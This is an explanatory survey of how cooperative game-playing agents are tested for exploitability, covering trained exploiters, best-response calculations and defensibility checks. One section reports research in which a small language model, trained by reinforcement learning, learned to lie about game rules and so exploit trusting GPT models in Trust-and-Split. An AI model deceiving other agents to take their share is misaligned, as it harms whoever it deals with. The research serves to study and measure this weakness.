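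To test exploitability, Badjatiya and colleagues trained one of these agents against a player that always defected, and another against a player that always cooperated. Both agents learned to defect every time. The researchers concluded that such agents resist exploitation and can exploit others.

The agent under test learned while its two opponents stayed fixed, so the experiment shows that the learning algorithm can adapt to those opponents, but not whether a trained policy can be exploited. If training with another status-quo agent had produced a policy that cooperated unconditionally, the experiment could have come out the same, even though that policy would be fully exploitable once frozen. To test whether the cooperative agent can be exploited, one would freeze it after training and train a new opponent against it.

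### Later tests with trained exploiters

In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) ran a test much closer to Lerer and Peysakhovich's. Their agent never observes the other player's rewards. It estimates them as the payoff it would get itself in the other player's position, and its cooperative policy gives weight to both players' estimated payoffs.

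They first trained a selfish agent with PPO against a version restricted to cooperation, using three repeated games. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperator earns 4 and the cooperator earns 0. Mutual cooperation earns each player 3, and mutual defection earns each 1. In the stag hunt, players who hunt together earn 4 each. If one hunts while the other forages, the forager earns 3 and the hunter loses 1. In the traveller's dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10. If the numbers match, both players earn that number. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number earns that number plus 2, and the other player earns the lower number minus 2.

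The table compares the results, averaged over the last five training episodes, with the payoffs of full mutual cooperation.

| Game | PPO agent earns | Cooperative agent earns | Exploiter's gain | Tested policy's loss | Payoff gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Stag hunt | 3.8 | 2.9 | −0.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 8.5 | 4.9 | −1.5 | 5.1 | 3.6 |

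Morri and colleagues describe the cooperative agent as easily exploited in all three games. The PPO agent earned more than its partner in each game, but it earned more than it would have from mutual cooperation only in the prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt, no such gain is possible because mutual cooperation already gives the highest payoff, 4. In the traveller's dilemma, a player can earn 11 by naming 9 against a partner who names 10. The PPO agent earned only 8.5, well below that, so its training may not have found the best way to exploit its partner.

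Morri and colleagues then let the agent switch between cooperating and defecting, using a rule modelled on amTFT. The agent keeps a running total of how much the partner's moves have reduced its own reward, whereas amTFT tracks how much the partner has gained. When the total passes a threshold, the agent defects for a set number of steps and then cooperates again.

The PPO learner came to cooperate with a frozen version of this agent. The players' combined payoff was 5.99 out of 6 in the prisoner's dilemma, 8.00 out of 8 in the stag hunt and 19.3 out of 20 in the traveller's dilemma. Two PPO agents playing each other had earned only 2, 4 and 14.

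The combined payoff also limits how much the learner could have gained by cheating. In the prisoner's dilemma, cheating a cooperator earns 1 extra point but lowers the total by 2, so a shortfall of 0.01 means the learner gained at most 0.005 on average. In the traveller's dilemma, the same reasoning gives a limit of 0.35, so that result is less conclusive.

Agents that adapt to their opponents can have a different weakness. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained an agent on 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma against randomly chosen simple strategies. The agent learned to identify its opponent's type during a game and respond well. They then froze the agent's network and trained a new agent against it. The frozen agent could still adapt within each game.

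The new agent learned to *extort* the frozen one. It behaved so that the frozen agent, in trying to improve its own payoff, cooperated more, and the new agent took the larger share of the rewards. This pattern held on average over ten random seeds. The new agent did not necessarily earn more than it would have from mutual cooperation, and the frozen agent was never meant to be a conditional cooperator. The experiment shows that responding well to simple, fixed strategies doesn't protect an agent from an opponent that has learned how that agent adapts.

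Lee and colleagues report a similar weakness in a simple learner that adjusts its policy after every match. They played it against an agent that used their own learning rule and had been trained partly against such learners. The simple learner ended up cooperating in 92.9% of rounds, while its opponent cooperated in 16.4%. When they replayed the matches with the opponent fixed at its final policy from the start, the learner cooperated in 14.1% of rounds. The exploitation therefore depended on the opponent changing its behaviour over time, which a fixed opponent such as always-defect cannot do.

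They also trained exploiters against their own rule. The exploiters could see the rule's current policy and choose a response after each update, so they had more information than an ordinary opponent. The exploitability they found was 0.376 before the rule had trained against exploiters and 0.144 afterwards. Those figures are for matching pennies, a zero-sum game, so they don't show how exploitable the rule is in a social dilemma.

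*Learning to Contest* (2026) applies the test to a shared resource that six agents can claim. The score is 1 when the division is fair and 6 when nothing restrains a free-rider. Policies trained only against an opponent that always claimed the resource scored 1.90 to 2.24 against a learned best response. Policies trained against learned exploiters scored 1.20 to 1.51, so a free-rider could still do better than under a fair division.

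All these agents were built for small games with fixed sets of moves. Piche and colleagues have run the same kind of test on frozen language models.

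## What have exploiters found against language models?

Unlike the agents in these small games, language models can talk, which gives them new ways to cooperate and cheat. Piche and colleagues designed a game, Trust-and-Split, in which players have to exchange information to cooperate well. They trained exploiters to play it against two of OpenAI's language models and against their own agents, which they had trained to cooperate conditionally.

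### How Trust-and-Split works

Two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. A round goes as follows:

1. Each player privately receives a hand: rock, paper or scissors. The usual rules decide which hand wins. A coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other.

2. The players send one message each, in turn. A player holding rock can't tell whether it has won until it learns whether the other holds paper or scissors.

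3. Each player proposes how many coins to keep, from 0 to 10.

4. If the proposals add up to 10 or less, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise the game divides the coins in proportion to the proposals, so a player who asks for *p* coins when the other asks for *q* receives 10*p*/(*p* + *q*).

5. The game reveals both hands and both proposals, and a new round begins.

The players earn most together when the one with the winning hand takes every coin, scoring 100 while the other scores 0. Each player has the winning hand about half the time, so both average 50 points a round. If both always ask for all ten coins, each gets five, which are worth 50 points with the winning hand and 5 with the losing one, an average of 27.5.

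The temptation to cheat comes only with the losing hand. Against an honest, cooperative partner, a player with the losing hand can leave the coins and earn 0, or ask for all ten, receive five and earn 5. If it lies about its hand and the partner believes it, the partner asks for nothing and the liar gets all ten coins, worth 10 points to it. Averaged over both hands, the payoffs per round are:

| Exploiter's behaviour towards a trusting cooperator | Exploiter earns | Tested policy earns | Exploiter's gain | Tested policy's loss | Payoff gap |
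|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always asks for every coin | 52.5 | 25 | 2.5 | 25 | 27.5 |
| Also lies, and the partner believes it | 55 | 0 | 5 | 50 | 55 |

No player can average more than 55 points a round, which is what taking every coin would earn. An exploiter can therefore gain at most 5 points a round over full cooperation, while its partner can lose all 50, so a wide payoff gap in this game comes mostly from the partner's losses.

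### Exploiting GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5 nano

Piche and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, as the exploiter, using a version of the policy-gradient method GRPO. They ran games in groups that shared a random seed and reinforced the replies that led to more reward than the group's average. The exploiter's reward was its own payoff, with a discount factor of 0.96.

The exploiter's first opponent was a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open-weight model from OpenAI, running at low reasoning effort. In an experiment with three random seeds, the exploiter began to exploit this opponent after about 50 training steps. One of its methods was to misstate which hand wins. For example, a player holding rock might claim that rock beats paper and ask for all the coins.

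GPT-OSS-120B could have caught such a lie from the rules of rock-paper-scissors, and the game revealed both hands at the end of each round. In a conversation that Piche and colleagues examined, its reasoning covered arithmetic but not the possibility that the other player might be deceiving it.

The exploiters seem to have learned this lie because it worked on a trusting partner. When Piche and colleagues trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in self-play, each for its own reward, the models also became greedy, but they reported their hands honestly and then asked for all ten coins. Lying gains nothing against a partner who will ask for every coin anyway.

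The pattern was similar against GPT-5 nano, a small model that OpenAI offers only through a paid service. The exploiter began to take advantage of it after roughly 150 steps, and the gap between their rewards kept growing. This was a single run because training took about 56 hours on one graphics processor and cost about $300 in fees.

The exploiter played badly against GPT-5 nano at first, so part of the later rise in its reward must come from learning the game. The fall in GPT-5 nano's own reward and the lies in the conversations are clearer evidence of exploitation. The exploiter's gain can't be calculated without a cooperative baseline for the same model. If the model often divides the coins badly, that baseline could be well below 50 and the gain could exceed 5.

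Both models used little reasoning in these tests and might be harder to deceive if they used more. They also date from 2025, and OpenAI has since replaced them with several newer versions of GPT-5.

### Agents trained to retaliate

Piche and colleagues then tested agents that they had trained with Advantage Alignment, a method that Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*. Ordinary policy-gradient training reinforces a move according to its *advantage*, which is how much better the agent does after the move than it would on average. Advantage Alignment adds a term that depends on the other player. The credit for a move at time *t* is

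A(t) + βγ B(t) [γA(t − 1) + γ²A(t − 2) + …]

where A is the agent's advantage, B is the other player's, γ is a discount factor and β sets the strength of the extra term. The sum in brackets is positive if the agent has done well recently, and training then favours moves that help the other player. If the agent has done badly, the sum is negative and training favours moves that hurt the other player. The agent thus learns to return good treatment and to punish bad treatment. Training requires both players' rewards, but the finished agent sees only what an ordinary player sees. In half of the training games, on average, the agent plays an earlier version of itself. This variety alone was not enough, because agents trained with β = 0 did not learn to cooperate.

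The resulting agents behaved much like tit-for-tat. In one game, the other player held the losing hand in round 6 and still asked for all ten coins. The agent did the same in round 7. The other player left the coins to the agent in round 8, and the agent left the coins to the other player in round 9.

Training succeeded for six of the eight seeds in Trust-and-Split. The other two ended with the payoff of constant defection. Piche and colleagues trace such failures to a growing mismatch between the probabilities the model used to write its replies and the probabilities the training software calculated for the same replies. The mismatch corrupted the updates, and the replies drifted away from the required format.

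Before training any exploiters against these agents, the researchers paired them with the greedy agents from self-play. For comparison, they also paired the greedy agents with unconditional cooperators, which they had trained to maximise the sum of both players' rewards. The gains and losses below are relative to the full-cooperation payoff of 50.

| Tested policy | Greedy agent earns | Tested policy earns | Exploiter's gain | Tested policy's loss | Payoff gap |
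|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperators | 50.6 | 17.5 | 0.6 | 32.5 | 33.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | 30.0 | 26.2 | −20.0 | 23.8 | 3.8 |

An agent that cooperated in the first round and defected in the other nine would earn 27.25 against a greedy partner's 30.0, so the Advantage Alignment agents seem to stop cooperating almost immediately. However, the averages cover all eight seeds, including the two failed agents, which are always greedy and so earn as much as a greedy partner. Including them makes the gap look slightly smaller. If those two earned 27.5, the other six averaged about 25.8 against their partners' 30.8, which is still a small gap.

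The greedy agents gained almost nothing from the unconditional cooperators, although they lowered the cooperators' scores by 32.5 points a round. The greedy agents had learned to play against copies of themselves and had no chance to adapt to a trusting partner. An exploiter trained against the cooperators could have gained up to 5 points.

Piche and colleagues next froze the Advantage Alignment agents and trained new exploiters against them. Over eight seeds, the exploiters learned to cooperate and found no way to earn more by cheating. An earlier version of the paper used only the six agents that had learned to cooperate. That selection is reasonable for testing whether successful training produces a robust agent, but it leaves out the one-in-four chance that training produces a greedy one. Greedy agents would pass a test that measured only the exploiter's gain, since a partner can't average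 more than 27.5 against an agent that always asks for everything.

The payoffs of Trust-and-Split also make it easy to deter cheating. A greedy proposal gains the cheat 5 points, or 10 with a successful lie. If the other agent retaliates by asking for all ten coins in the next round, the cheat loses 50 points with the winning hand and nothing with the losing one, an average of 24 after discounting. Retaliating 42% of the time would therefore be enough to make even a successful lie unprofitable. In the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, a defector gains 2 points and loses 2.88 in the next round if the other player retaliates, so deterrence requires retaliating about 70% of the time. An agent with weak or unreliable retaliation could pass in Trust-and-Split and fail in the prisoner's dilemma, where Piche and colleagues tested their agents against a constant defector.

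Retaliation can't work in the last round. Piche and colleagues made every game exactly ten rounds long to save computation, so an exploiter that can recognise the tenth round does best to defect in it. They do not report how the exploiters played that round. Defecting there would help an exploiter only when it held the losing hand, and would add at most 0.5 points a round to its average, which would be hard to notice in a graph of its overall reward.

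Piche and colleagues acknowledge that they measured robustness empirically and offer no worst-case guarantee. Eight runs without an exploit don't rule out one that training seldom finds, and the exploiters may have been too weak to find one that a more capable model could. A weak exploiter makes the results for GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5 nano more worrying, though, because a model with only 7 billion parameters was able to cheat them.

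### Exploiters that switch policy by rule

Two years earlier, language models had also been too trusting. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) changed the rules of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of negotiation and conquest, so that players could gain by making peace. Each year, a player gains one point for every supply centre it controls and loses one for every military unit it keeps. Everyone can do well by disarming, but a player who stays armed can then seize its neighbours' centres.

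Mukobi and colleagues built players by prompting models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, which newer models have long since replaced. The better ones often disarmed together and scored well. To see whether a defector could profit, the researchers wrote an exploiter that switched between two existing policies:

1. It began by playing like the peaceful GPT-4 agent.

2. Once the other players had ten or fewer units between them, or after three years, it switched to a policy that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning for ordinary Diplomacy without messages. This policy set about conquering supply centres.

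3. Once an exploiter held more than ten centres, or with two years left, it returned to the GPT-4 policy, disarmed and collected points.

They had first tried prompting language models to act as exploiters, which worked much less well.

Mukobi and colleagues use a measure close to the exploiter's gain. They take the points a country earned as an exploiter and subtract that country's average from five games where everyone used the tested agent. A single exploiter could profit at the others' expense. They also tested pairs of exploiters, scoring each pair by its less successful member. Pairs conquered more of the map but had lower exploitability scores, because they had to share the territory and nobody had designed them to work together.

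The tested agents left centres undefended, kept disarming next to aggressive neighbours and rarely organised a joint defence. They still believed the exploiters had peaceful motives long after the attacks had begun.

This test covers one plan of attack, with timing that the researchers fixed in advance. An exploiter trained against these agents might have timed its attack better, so the agents could be more exploitable than the test suggests. The estimates are also noisy, because the researchers played only one game for each choice of exploiting countries. They then took the best result among those choices, so the figure may partly reflect luck.

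### Training against frozen negotiators

In 2026, researchers trained language models against frozen ones in commercial negotiations. The training set-up is the same as for an exploiter, although the researchers wanted better negotiators and were not testing the frozen models.

In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a buyer to bargain over products from Amazon. The buyer and seller were both copies of Qwen3-30B, and only the buyer learned. The buyer had a secret budget and the seller had a secret cost. If they agreed on a price, the buyer's reward was the amount it saved below its budget, divided by the difference between its budget and the seller's cost. The reward was 1 if the buyer paid only the seller's cost, and 0 if it paid its whole budget or failed to reach a deal.

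The buyer's average reward on products it had not seen was 0.013 without training and 0.766 with it. The untrained buyer, with a budget of $56 for a $70 beauty product, opened at $50 and soon agreed to pay the full $56. The trained buyer opened at $10 and closed at $30.

The seller was easy to bargain down. But where a deal is possible, a lower price moves money from the seller to the buyer without destroying value, unlike cheating in Trust-and-Split. Liu and colleagues' software intercepted any reply in which the seller broke its cost limit, so the buyer could never learn to talk the seller into selling at a loss. This made the training more realistic for their purpose, but a test of the seller's weaknesses would need to allow such replies.

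The trained buyer's reward depended heavily on the seller's instructions. The buyer still earned 0.695 against a seller told to beg for a higher price, but it earned 0.499 against an insulting seller and only 0.117 against one told to refuse nearly every offer. Changing the prompt may therefore protect a frozen model considerably. However, the buyer had not trained against these versions of the seller, and a buyer that had might do better.

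The buyer's tactics also worked on GPT-5.4, a stronger model that it had not trained against. The trained buyer earned 0.408 against GPT-5.4, while the untrained version earned −0.274. A weakness found with a cheap local model can therefore be worth testing for in an expensive one.

In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained sellers based on four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 against newer opponents, frozen GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini buyers. The contracts had seven or more terms, and the two sides cared about them to different degrees, so a good deal could benefit both. They then tested each seller in 1,152 negotiations with two buyers it had not faced in training, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra. Scores ran from −0.3 for no deal to 1 for the seller's ideal contract.

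With the same learning rate, which sets how far each update changes the model, training improved the smallest seller's score by 0.001 and the largest seller's by 0.078. Tripling the learning rate raised the smallest seller's score by a further 0.036, so a tester who had tried only that seller at the original rate might have wrongly concluded that there was nothing to learn. These gains are modest and come from one training run for each setting. They measure how well the sellers' tactics transferred to new buyers, rather than how much the original buyers would concede. They also aren't enough to show exploitation, because a seller can earn more by finding trades that suit both sides.

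When Tabacof and Joglekar trained the smallest seller at ten times the original learning rate, its score improved by 0.050 over the untrained model, but in 91.6% of its turns fragments of its formatted offer spilled into the message the buyer read. It also did much better against GPT-5.6-Terra than against Claude Sonnet 5. The difference was 0.175, compared with 0.032 to 0.079 for the other sellers of that size. The seller had trained only against GPT models, so it may have learned habits that work mainly on that family. With only one test buyer from each family, though, the difference could also be particular to those two models. Finding out whether an exploit is general would require testing it on models from several companies.

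### What benchmarks without exploiters measure

Most evaluations of cooperation between language models do not train an opponent. For example, *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six models play one another in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash. When pairs of models repeated a game with an 80% chance of another round after each one, they averaged 0.587 on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

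Tewolde and colleagues then simulated a population in which the more successful models became more common. After 1,000 steps, the average payoff had risen to 0.992. This is good evidence that selection among these six models favours cooperation when games repeat, because a model that did better by exploiting the others than by cooperating could have spread.

However, the simulation, like a tournament, compares only the strategies that enter it. A population of models that all behaved like tit-for-two-tats would score 1 on this scale and still be exploitable. CoopEval measures how well models do with each other, which matters if they will mostly meet models like these, but not how much an opponent could earn by studying one of them.

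Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, examine a model's responses more completely. They ask the model to describe a strategy and then write it as a program. In a seven-round game with four players, the program receives only the number of other players who cooperated in each round. That number has four possible values, so there are 5,461 possible histories before the program's seven decisions, few enough to test them all. They use the results to compare how cooperative the strategies are, and do not work out how much an opponent could gain. But once a strategy's response to every history is known, a best response to it can be calculated without training an exploiter.

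## Which exploits can be found or ruled out by calculation?

Anyone who knows how a policy responds to every history can calculate a best response to it. Long games have too many histories for this, but many conditional cooperators respond only to the last few rounds. For these policies, a calculation can cover every possible opponent, including those that remember the whole game, and either find the best exploit or prove that none exists. Several such checks exist, but they use different definitions of an exploit, so a policy can pass one and fail another.

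### Memory-one policies

A memory-one policy chooses its move based only on the outcome of the previous round. CD means a round in which the tested policy cooperated and its opponent defected, and CC, DC and DD follow the same order. The policy consists of an opening move and four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

| Policy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
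|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always-defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Win-stay lose-shift repeats its last move if that move earned 5 or 3, and switches if it earned 1 or 0.

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that an opponent doesn't need a long memory to find the weaknesses of such a policy. If the game goes on indefinitely and only average payoffs matter, any opponent with a longer memory gets the same score against the policy as some memory-one opponent would.

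For example, an opponent that uses the whole history might cooperate after 70% of CC rounds. A simpler opponent could cooperate with probability 0.7 after CC and match the first opponent's cooperation rates after the other three outcomes. The tested policy's next move depends only on the last outcome, so knowing about older rounds doesn't help an opponent predict it. Each outcome therefore comes up as often with the simpler opponent as with the original, and each player's average payoff is the same. A tester can ignore all longer-memory opponents and check only those described by four probabilities.

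A similar result holds with discounting. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) proves that if a policy depends only on the last few rounds, at least one best response to it depends only on those same rounds.

Both results assume that the opponent faces one known policy. If it could be facing any of several, a longer memory may help it work out which one. Glynatsi and Knight (2019), in *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*, generated 152 random pairs of memory-one policies and looked for the single strategy that did best on average against each pair. A strategy that also remembered its opponent's first two moves always did at least as well as the best memory-one strategy, and often better.

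### Calculating the best response

When two memory-one policies meet, the outcome of each round determines the probabilities of the next round's outcomes. For example, the chance that CC follows CC is the product of the two players' probabilities of cooperating after CC. Solving a small set of linear equations gives the long-run share of rounds that end in each outcome. Multiplying each share by a player's payoff for that outcome and adding the results gives that player's average payoff without simulating any games.

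Glynatsi and Knight show that the opponent's average payoff is a ratio of two quadratic expressions in its four probabilities. They find the maximum by listing every candidate in which each probability is 0, 1 or at a point where the payoff stops rising or falling, and comparing the payoffs. The method also works against several policies at once, but the equations become intractable for large groups. For those, they use a numerical search that can miss the optimum, so its result, like a trained exploiter's, is only a lower bound on the maximum payoff.

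The problem is simpler against a single policy. Wang and Lin (2019), in *Pure Strategy Best Responses to Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games*, consider tested policies whose four probabilities all lie strictly between 0 and 1. They prove that if an opponent changes one of its own probabilities and keeps the other three fixed, its payoff moves in only one direction. The opponent can therefore push each probability to 0 or 1 without losing anything, so at least one best response is *pure*, or free of randomness. There are only 16 pure memory-one strategies. One of them repeats its own opening move forever, and some of the others always earn the same as each other, which leaves 11 to compare.

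Eleven short calculations, one for each of the same opponents, also give the exact maximum of the other two measures. McAvoy and Nowak (2019), in *Reactive Learning Strategies for Iterated Games*, plot the two players' average payoffs against each other and prove that every pair of payoffs possible against such a policy lies inside a polygon whose corners come from these 11 opponents. The exploiter's gain, the tested policy's loss and the payoff gap all change linearly with the payoffs, so each is largest at a corner, though not necessarily the same one.

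McAvoy and Nowak extend these limits to some policies that learn during the game. Their learners have a probability of cooperating, which they raise or lower after each move by the opponent. If the adjustment follows a linear rule, the learner has a memory-one counterpart, and any pair of payoffs possible against the learner is also possible against the counterpart. Ruling out an exploit against the counterpart therefore rules it out against the learner too.

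For longer memories, Wang and Lin treat each possible recent history as a state and solve the resulting single-agent problem, much like the two-state calculation for tit-for-tat. They prove that a pure best response still exists. One of their examples is a noisy tit-for-two-tats, which cooperates with probability 0.1 after two defections in a row and 0.9 otherwise. The best response to it is to alternate between cooperating and defecting. This earns 2.7 when the exploiter cooperates and 4.6 when it defects, an average of 3.65, which is 0.95 a round more than always cooperating. Wang and Lin give the average as 2.67, but this must be a mistake, because always cooperating would earn 2.7.

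Calculation can also cover whole families of tested policies. Using a program that checks logical formulas, Wang and Lin prove that always-defect is a best response to any policy that cooperates with the same probability after every outcome, for any prisoner's dilemma payoffs. Against a mixed group of opponents, however, there may be no deterministic best response. In one group of ten opponents, the best deterministic memory-one strategy averaged 1.90, while a strategy that sometimes randomised averaged 2.02.

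### The graph test for defensibility

A policy is *defensible* if no opponent can get a higher long-run average payoff than the policy does. This condition concerns the gap between the two payoffs, and a tester can check it without finding a best response. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* (Murase and Baek, 2020) checks it for deterministic policies by drawing a graph.

1. Draw a node for every possible recent history. A memory-one policy has four: CC, CD, DC and DD.

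2. From each node, draw two arrows to the histories that could come next, one for each move the opponent could make. The tested policy's own move is already determined.

3. Label the arrows leaving each node with the tested policy's payoff minus the opponent's in the latest round. This is −5 after CD, +5 after DC and 0 after CC or DD. (Murase and Baek use −1 and +1, which gives the same verdict.)

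4. Look for a cycle, a path that returns to its starting node, whose labels add up to a negative number.

An opponent can repeat a negative cycle forever and pull further ahead each time. If there is no negative cycle, the opponent can't keep pulling ahead, because any long path through a finite graph consists of cycles plus a short remainder. The remainder can leave the opponent a few points ahead, but this doesn't affect a long-run average.

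The graphs for tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift differ only in what follows DC and DD:

| Latest round | Payoff difference | Next round against tit-for-tat | Next round against win-stay lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 0 | CC or CD | CC or CD |
| CD | −5 | DC or DD | DC or DD |
| DC | +5 | CC or CD | DC or DD |
| DD | 0 | DC or DD | CC or CD |

Tit-for-tat passes. After CD, the game can only go to DC or DD, and the same is true after DD. The opponent can't get back to CD without going through DC, so tit-for-tat recovers each loss of 5 before it can lose 5 again. The opponent is never more than 5 points ahead, however long the game lasts.

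Win-stay lose-shift fails because the game alternates between CD and DD when the opponent always defects. Over each cycle, the opponent earns 5 and then 1, while win-stay lose-shift earns 0 and then 1, so the labels on the cycle add up to −5.

There is a shortcut for memory-one policies, including those that randomise. In *Invincible Strategies of Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wang and Lin (2017) prove that a memory-one policy is defensible if it never cooperates after DD and its probabilities of cooperating after CD and DC add up to at most 1. The probability after CD must also be below 1, since otherwise the policy could cooperate with a constant defector forever. Tit-for-tat passes, because its two probabilities add up to exactly 1 and it meets the other conditions. Win-stay lose-shift fails the first condition because it always cooperates after DD.

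### Longer memories

A policy with a memory of three rounds has 64 nodes, too many to check by eye. Murase and Baek use the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, which keeps a table of the lowest total found so far on any path from one node to another. For each node in turn, it checks whether a detour through that node would lower any of the totals. If the total from a node back to itself falls below zero, the graph contains a negative cycle. For win-stay lose-shift, the path from CD to DD totals −5 and the path from DD to CD totals 0. Joining them at DD gives a total of −5 from CD back to itself, so the strategy can be exploited.

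A policy that remembers *m* rounds has 4^*m* nodes, and the algorithm's running time grows with the cube of the number of nodes. Each extra round of memory therefore multiplies the work by 64. The algorithm takes about 262,000 steps for three rounds, which is trivial for a computer, but about 10¹⁸ for ten.

Finding every defensible policy is much harder than checking one, because there are 16 deterministic memory-one policies, 65,536 with a memory of two rounds and about 1.84 × 10¹⁹ with a memory of three. Murase and Baek covered all of these on a supercomputer. They filled in each policy one response at a time and abandoned it as soon as the arrows drawn so far formed a negative cycle, since every completion of the policy would contain the same cycle.

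A policy is *efficient* if two copies of it keep cooperating almost all the time even when they occasionally make mistakes. Tit-for-tat is not efficient, because one mistake starts a series of retaliations. No memory-one policy is both defensible and efficient. With a memory of two rounds, 7,639 policies are efficient and 2,144 are defensible, but only eight are both. With a memory of three rounds, about 7 trillion are both, but that is fewer than one in 2 million. Murase and Baek (2023) note in *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity* that a random search would have a negligible chance of finding one.

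Murase and Baek single out one of these policies, CAPRI, because a few rules describe it. It cooperates after mutual cooperation, punishes a defection once, accepts one punishment for its own mistake and takes opportunities to escape from mutual defection. Otherwise, it defects. It must remember three rounds because an opponent could repeatedly exploit a version that remembered only two.

A proof may still be possible when there are too many policies to search. For example, a game with three players and a memory of three rounds has about 10¹⁵⁴ deterministic policies. Murase and Baek designed a version of CAPRI for any number of players and proved directly that it is defensible (*Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game*, 2021). If a partner breaks full cooperation, the policy doesn't cooperate again until it has recovered its own loss, so a partner can't exploit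 it repeatedly.

Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, use a different criterion: whether a partner maximises its own payoff by cooperating fully. They identify which policies meet it among those that react to the partner's last *n* moves, and their results hold even if the partner remembers more than *n* moves.

### When the checks disagree

If future payoffs count as much as present ones, the exploiter also can't gain against a defensible policy. The exploiter can't earn more than the tested policy, and the two can't average more than 6 a round between them, so the exploiter can't average more than 3.

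This argument fails under discounting because early rounds count for more. Tit-for-tat is defensible, but at a discount factor of 0.6 an opponent gains by alternating between defection and cooperation.

Win-stay lose-shift shows the opposite disagreement. It is not defensible, but without discounting a constant defector averages 3 a round against it, the same as a cooperator. A tester who measured only the exploiter's gain would pass it, although it averages 0.5 against the defector. With discounting, the defector earns (5 + δ)/(1 + δ) a round, which is above 3 for any δ below 1. At δ = 0.9 the defector earns 3.105, while win-stay lose-shift earns 0.47 instead of the 3 it would earn against a cooperator.

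| Tested policy | Discount factor | Defensible? | Opponent | Exploiter's gain | Tested policy's loss | Payoff gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 0.6 | Yes | Alternates, defecting first | 0.125 | 1.125 | 1.25 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 0.9 | No | Always-defect | 0.105 | 2.526 | 2.632 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | None | No | Always-defect | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The exploiters' gains in the first two rows are about the same, but win-stay lose-shift loses more than twice as much as tit-for-tat.

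Whether a pair of strategies is an equilibrium also depends on the exact payoffs. Lerer and Peysakhovich describe two win-stay lose-shift players as an equilibrium, which contradicts the result at δ = 0.9. They use a different scale, on which mutual defection pays 0, mutual cooperation pays 1 and defecting on a cooperator pays *w*. A constant defector then earns *w*/(1 + δ) a round against win-stay lose-shift, so the pair is an equilibrium only if *w* is at most 1 + δ. The usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 correspond to *w* = 2, slightly above the limit of 1.9 at δ = 0.9. Defensibility does not depend on the exact payoffs, because the graph test gives the same answer whenever a player who defects on a cooperator earns more than the cooperator.

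A policy can also pass both checks without being cooperative. Press and Dyson discovered *extortionate* strategies, which force a fixed relationship between the two players' payoffs. One of them cooperates with probabilities 11/13, 1/2, 7/26 and 0 after CC, CD, DC and DD, and its average payoff always exceeds the mutual-defection payoff of 1 by three times as much as its opponent's does. It is defensible, and an opponent does best by always cooperating with it, but then the opponent averages only 1.91 while the extortionate strategy averages 3.73. A tester who checked only whether the exploiter learned to cooperate would miss this inequality.

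### When the last round is known

If a game has a known last round, an opponent of tit-for-tat can cooperate until then and defect in the last round, earning 5 points instead of 3. Working backwards shows that this is the best response. With one round left, defecting is better. With two left, cooperating and then defecting earns 3 + 5 = 8, while defecting twice earns 5 + 1 = 6. Each extra round adds another 3, so the opponent gains 2 points over cooperating throughout, however long the game is.

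Cooperation breaks down completely only when both players reason backwards from the last round. A frozen tit-for-tat keeps cooperating in the second-last round whatever its opponent plans to do in the last, so the opponent still has a reason to cooperate until the last round.

An opponent can also gain at most 2 points against win-stay lose-shift, but can do much more damage. In a nine-round game, full cooperation earns each player 27 points. An opponent can earn 29 either by cooperating until the last round and then defecting, or by defecting throughout. Win-stay lose-shift scores 24 in the first case and only 4 in the second. Both opponents are best responses, so an exploiter rewarded only for its own payoff could learn either one, and a tester could report a loss of 3 points or 23.

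### The theorem for approximate Markov tit-for-tat

For games with many states, a theorem can sometimes do what a search through all opponents cannot. Lerer and Peysakhovich prove one for an idealised version of amTFT, which punishes a partner for long enough to cancel its gains from cheating. They assume that:

- the agent has exact cooperative and defecting policies, and knows exactly how much each move is worth to its partner;
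- there is no noise, and any gain from cheating, however small, triggers punishment;
- during the punishment, the partner can do no better than follow the defecting policy itself;
- all cooperative policies work together and divide the payoffs in the same way;
- in every state, permanent mutual defection would cost the partner more than *d*/δ compared with permanent cooperation, where *d* is the most it can gain from a single uncooperative move.

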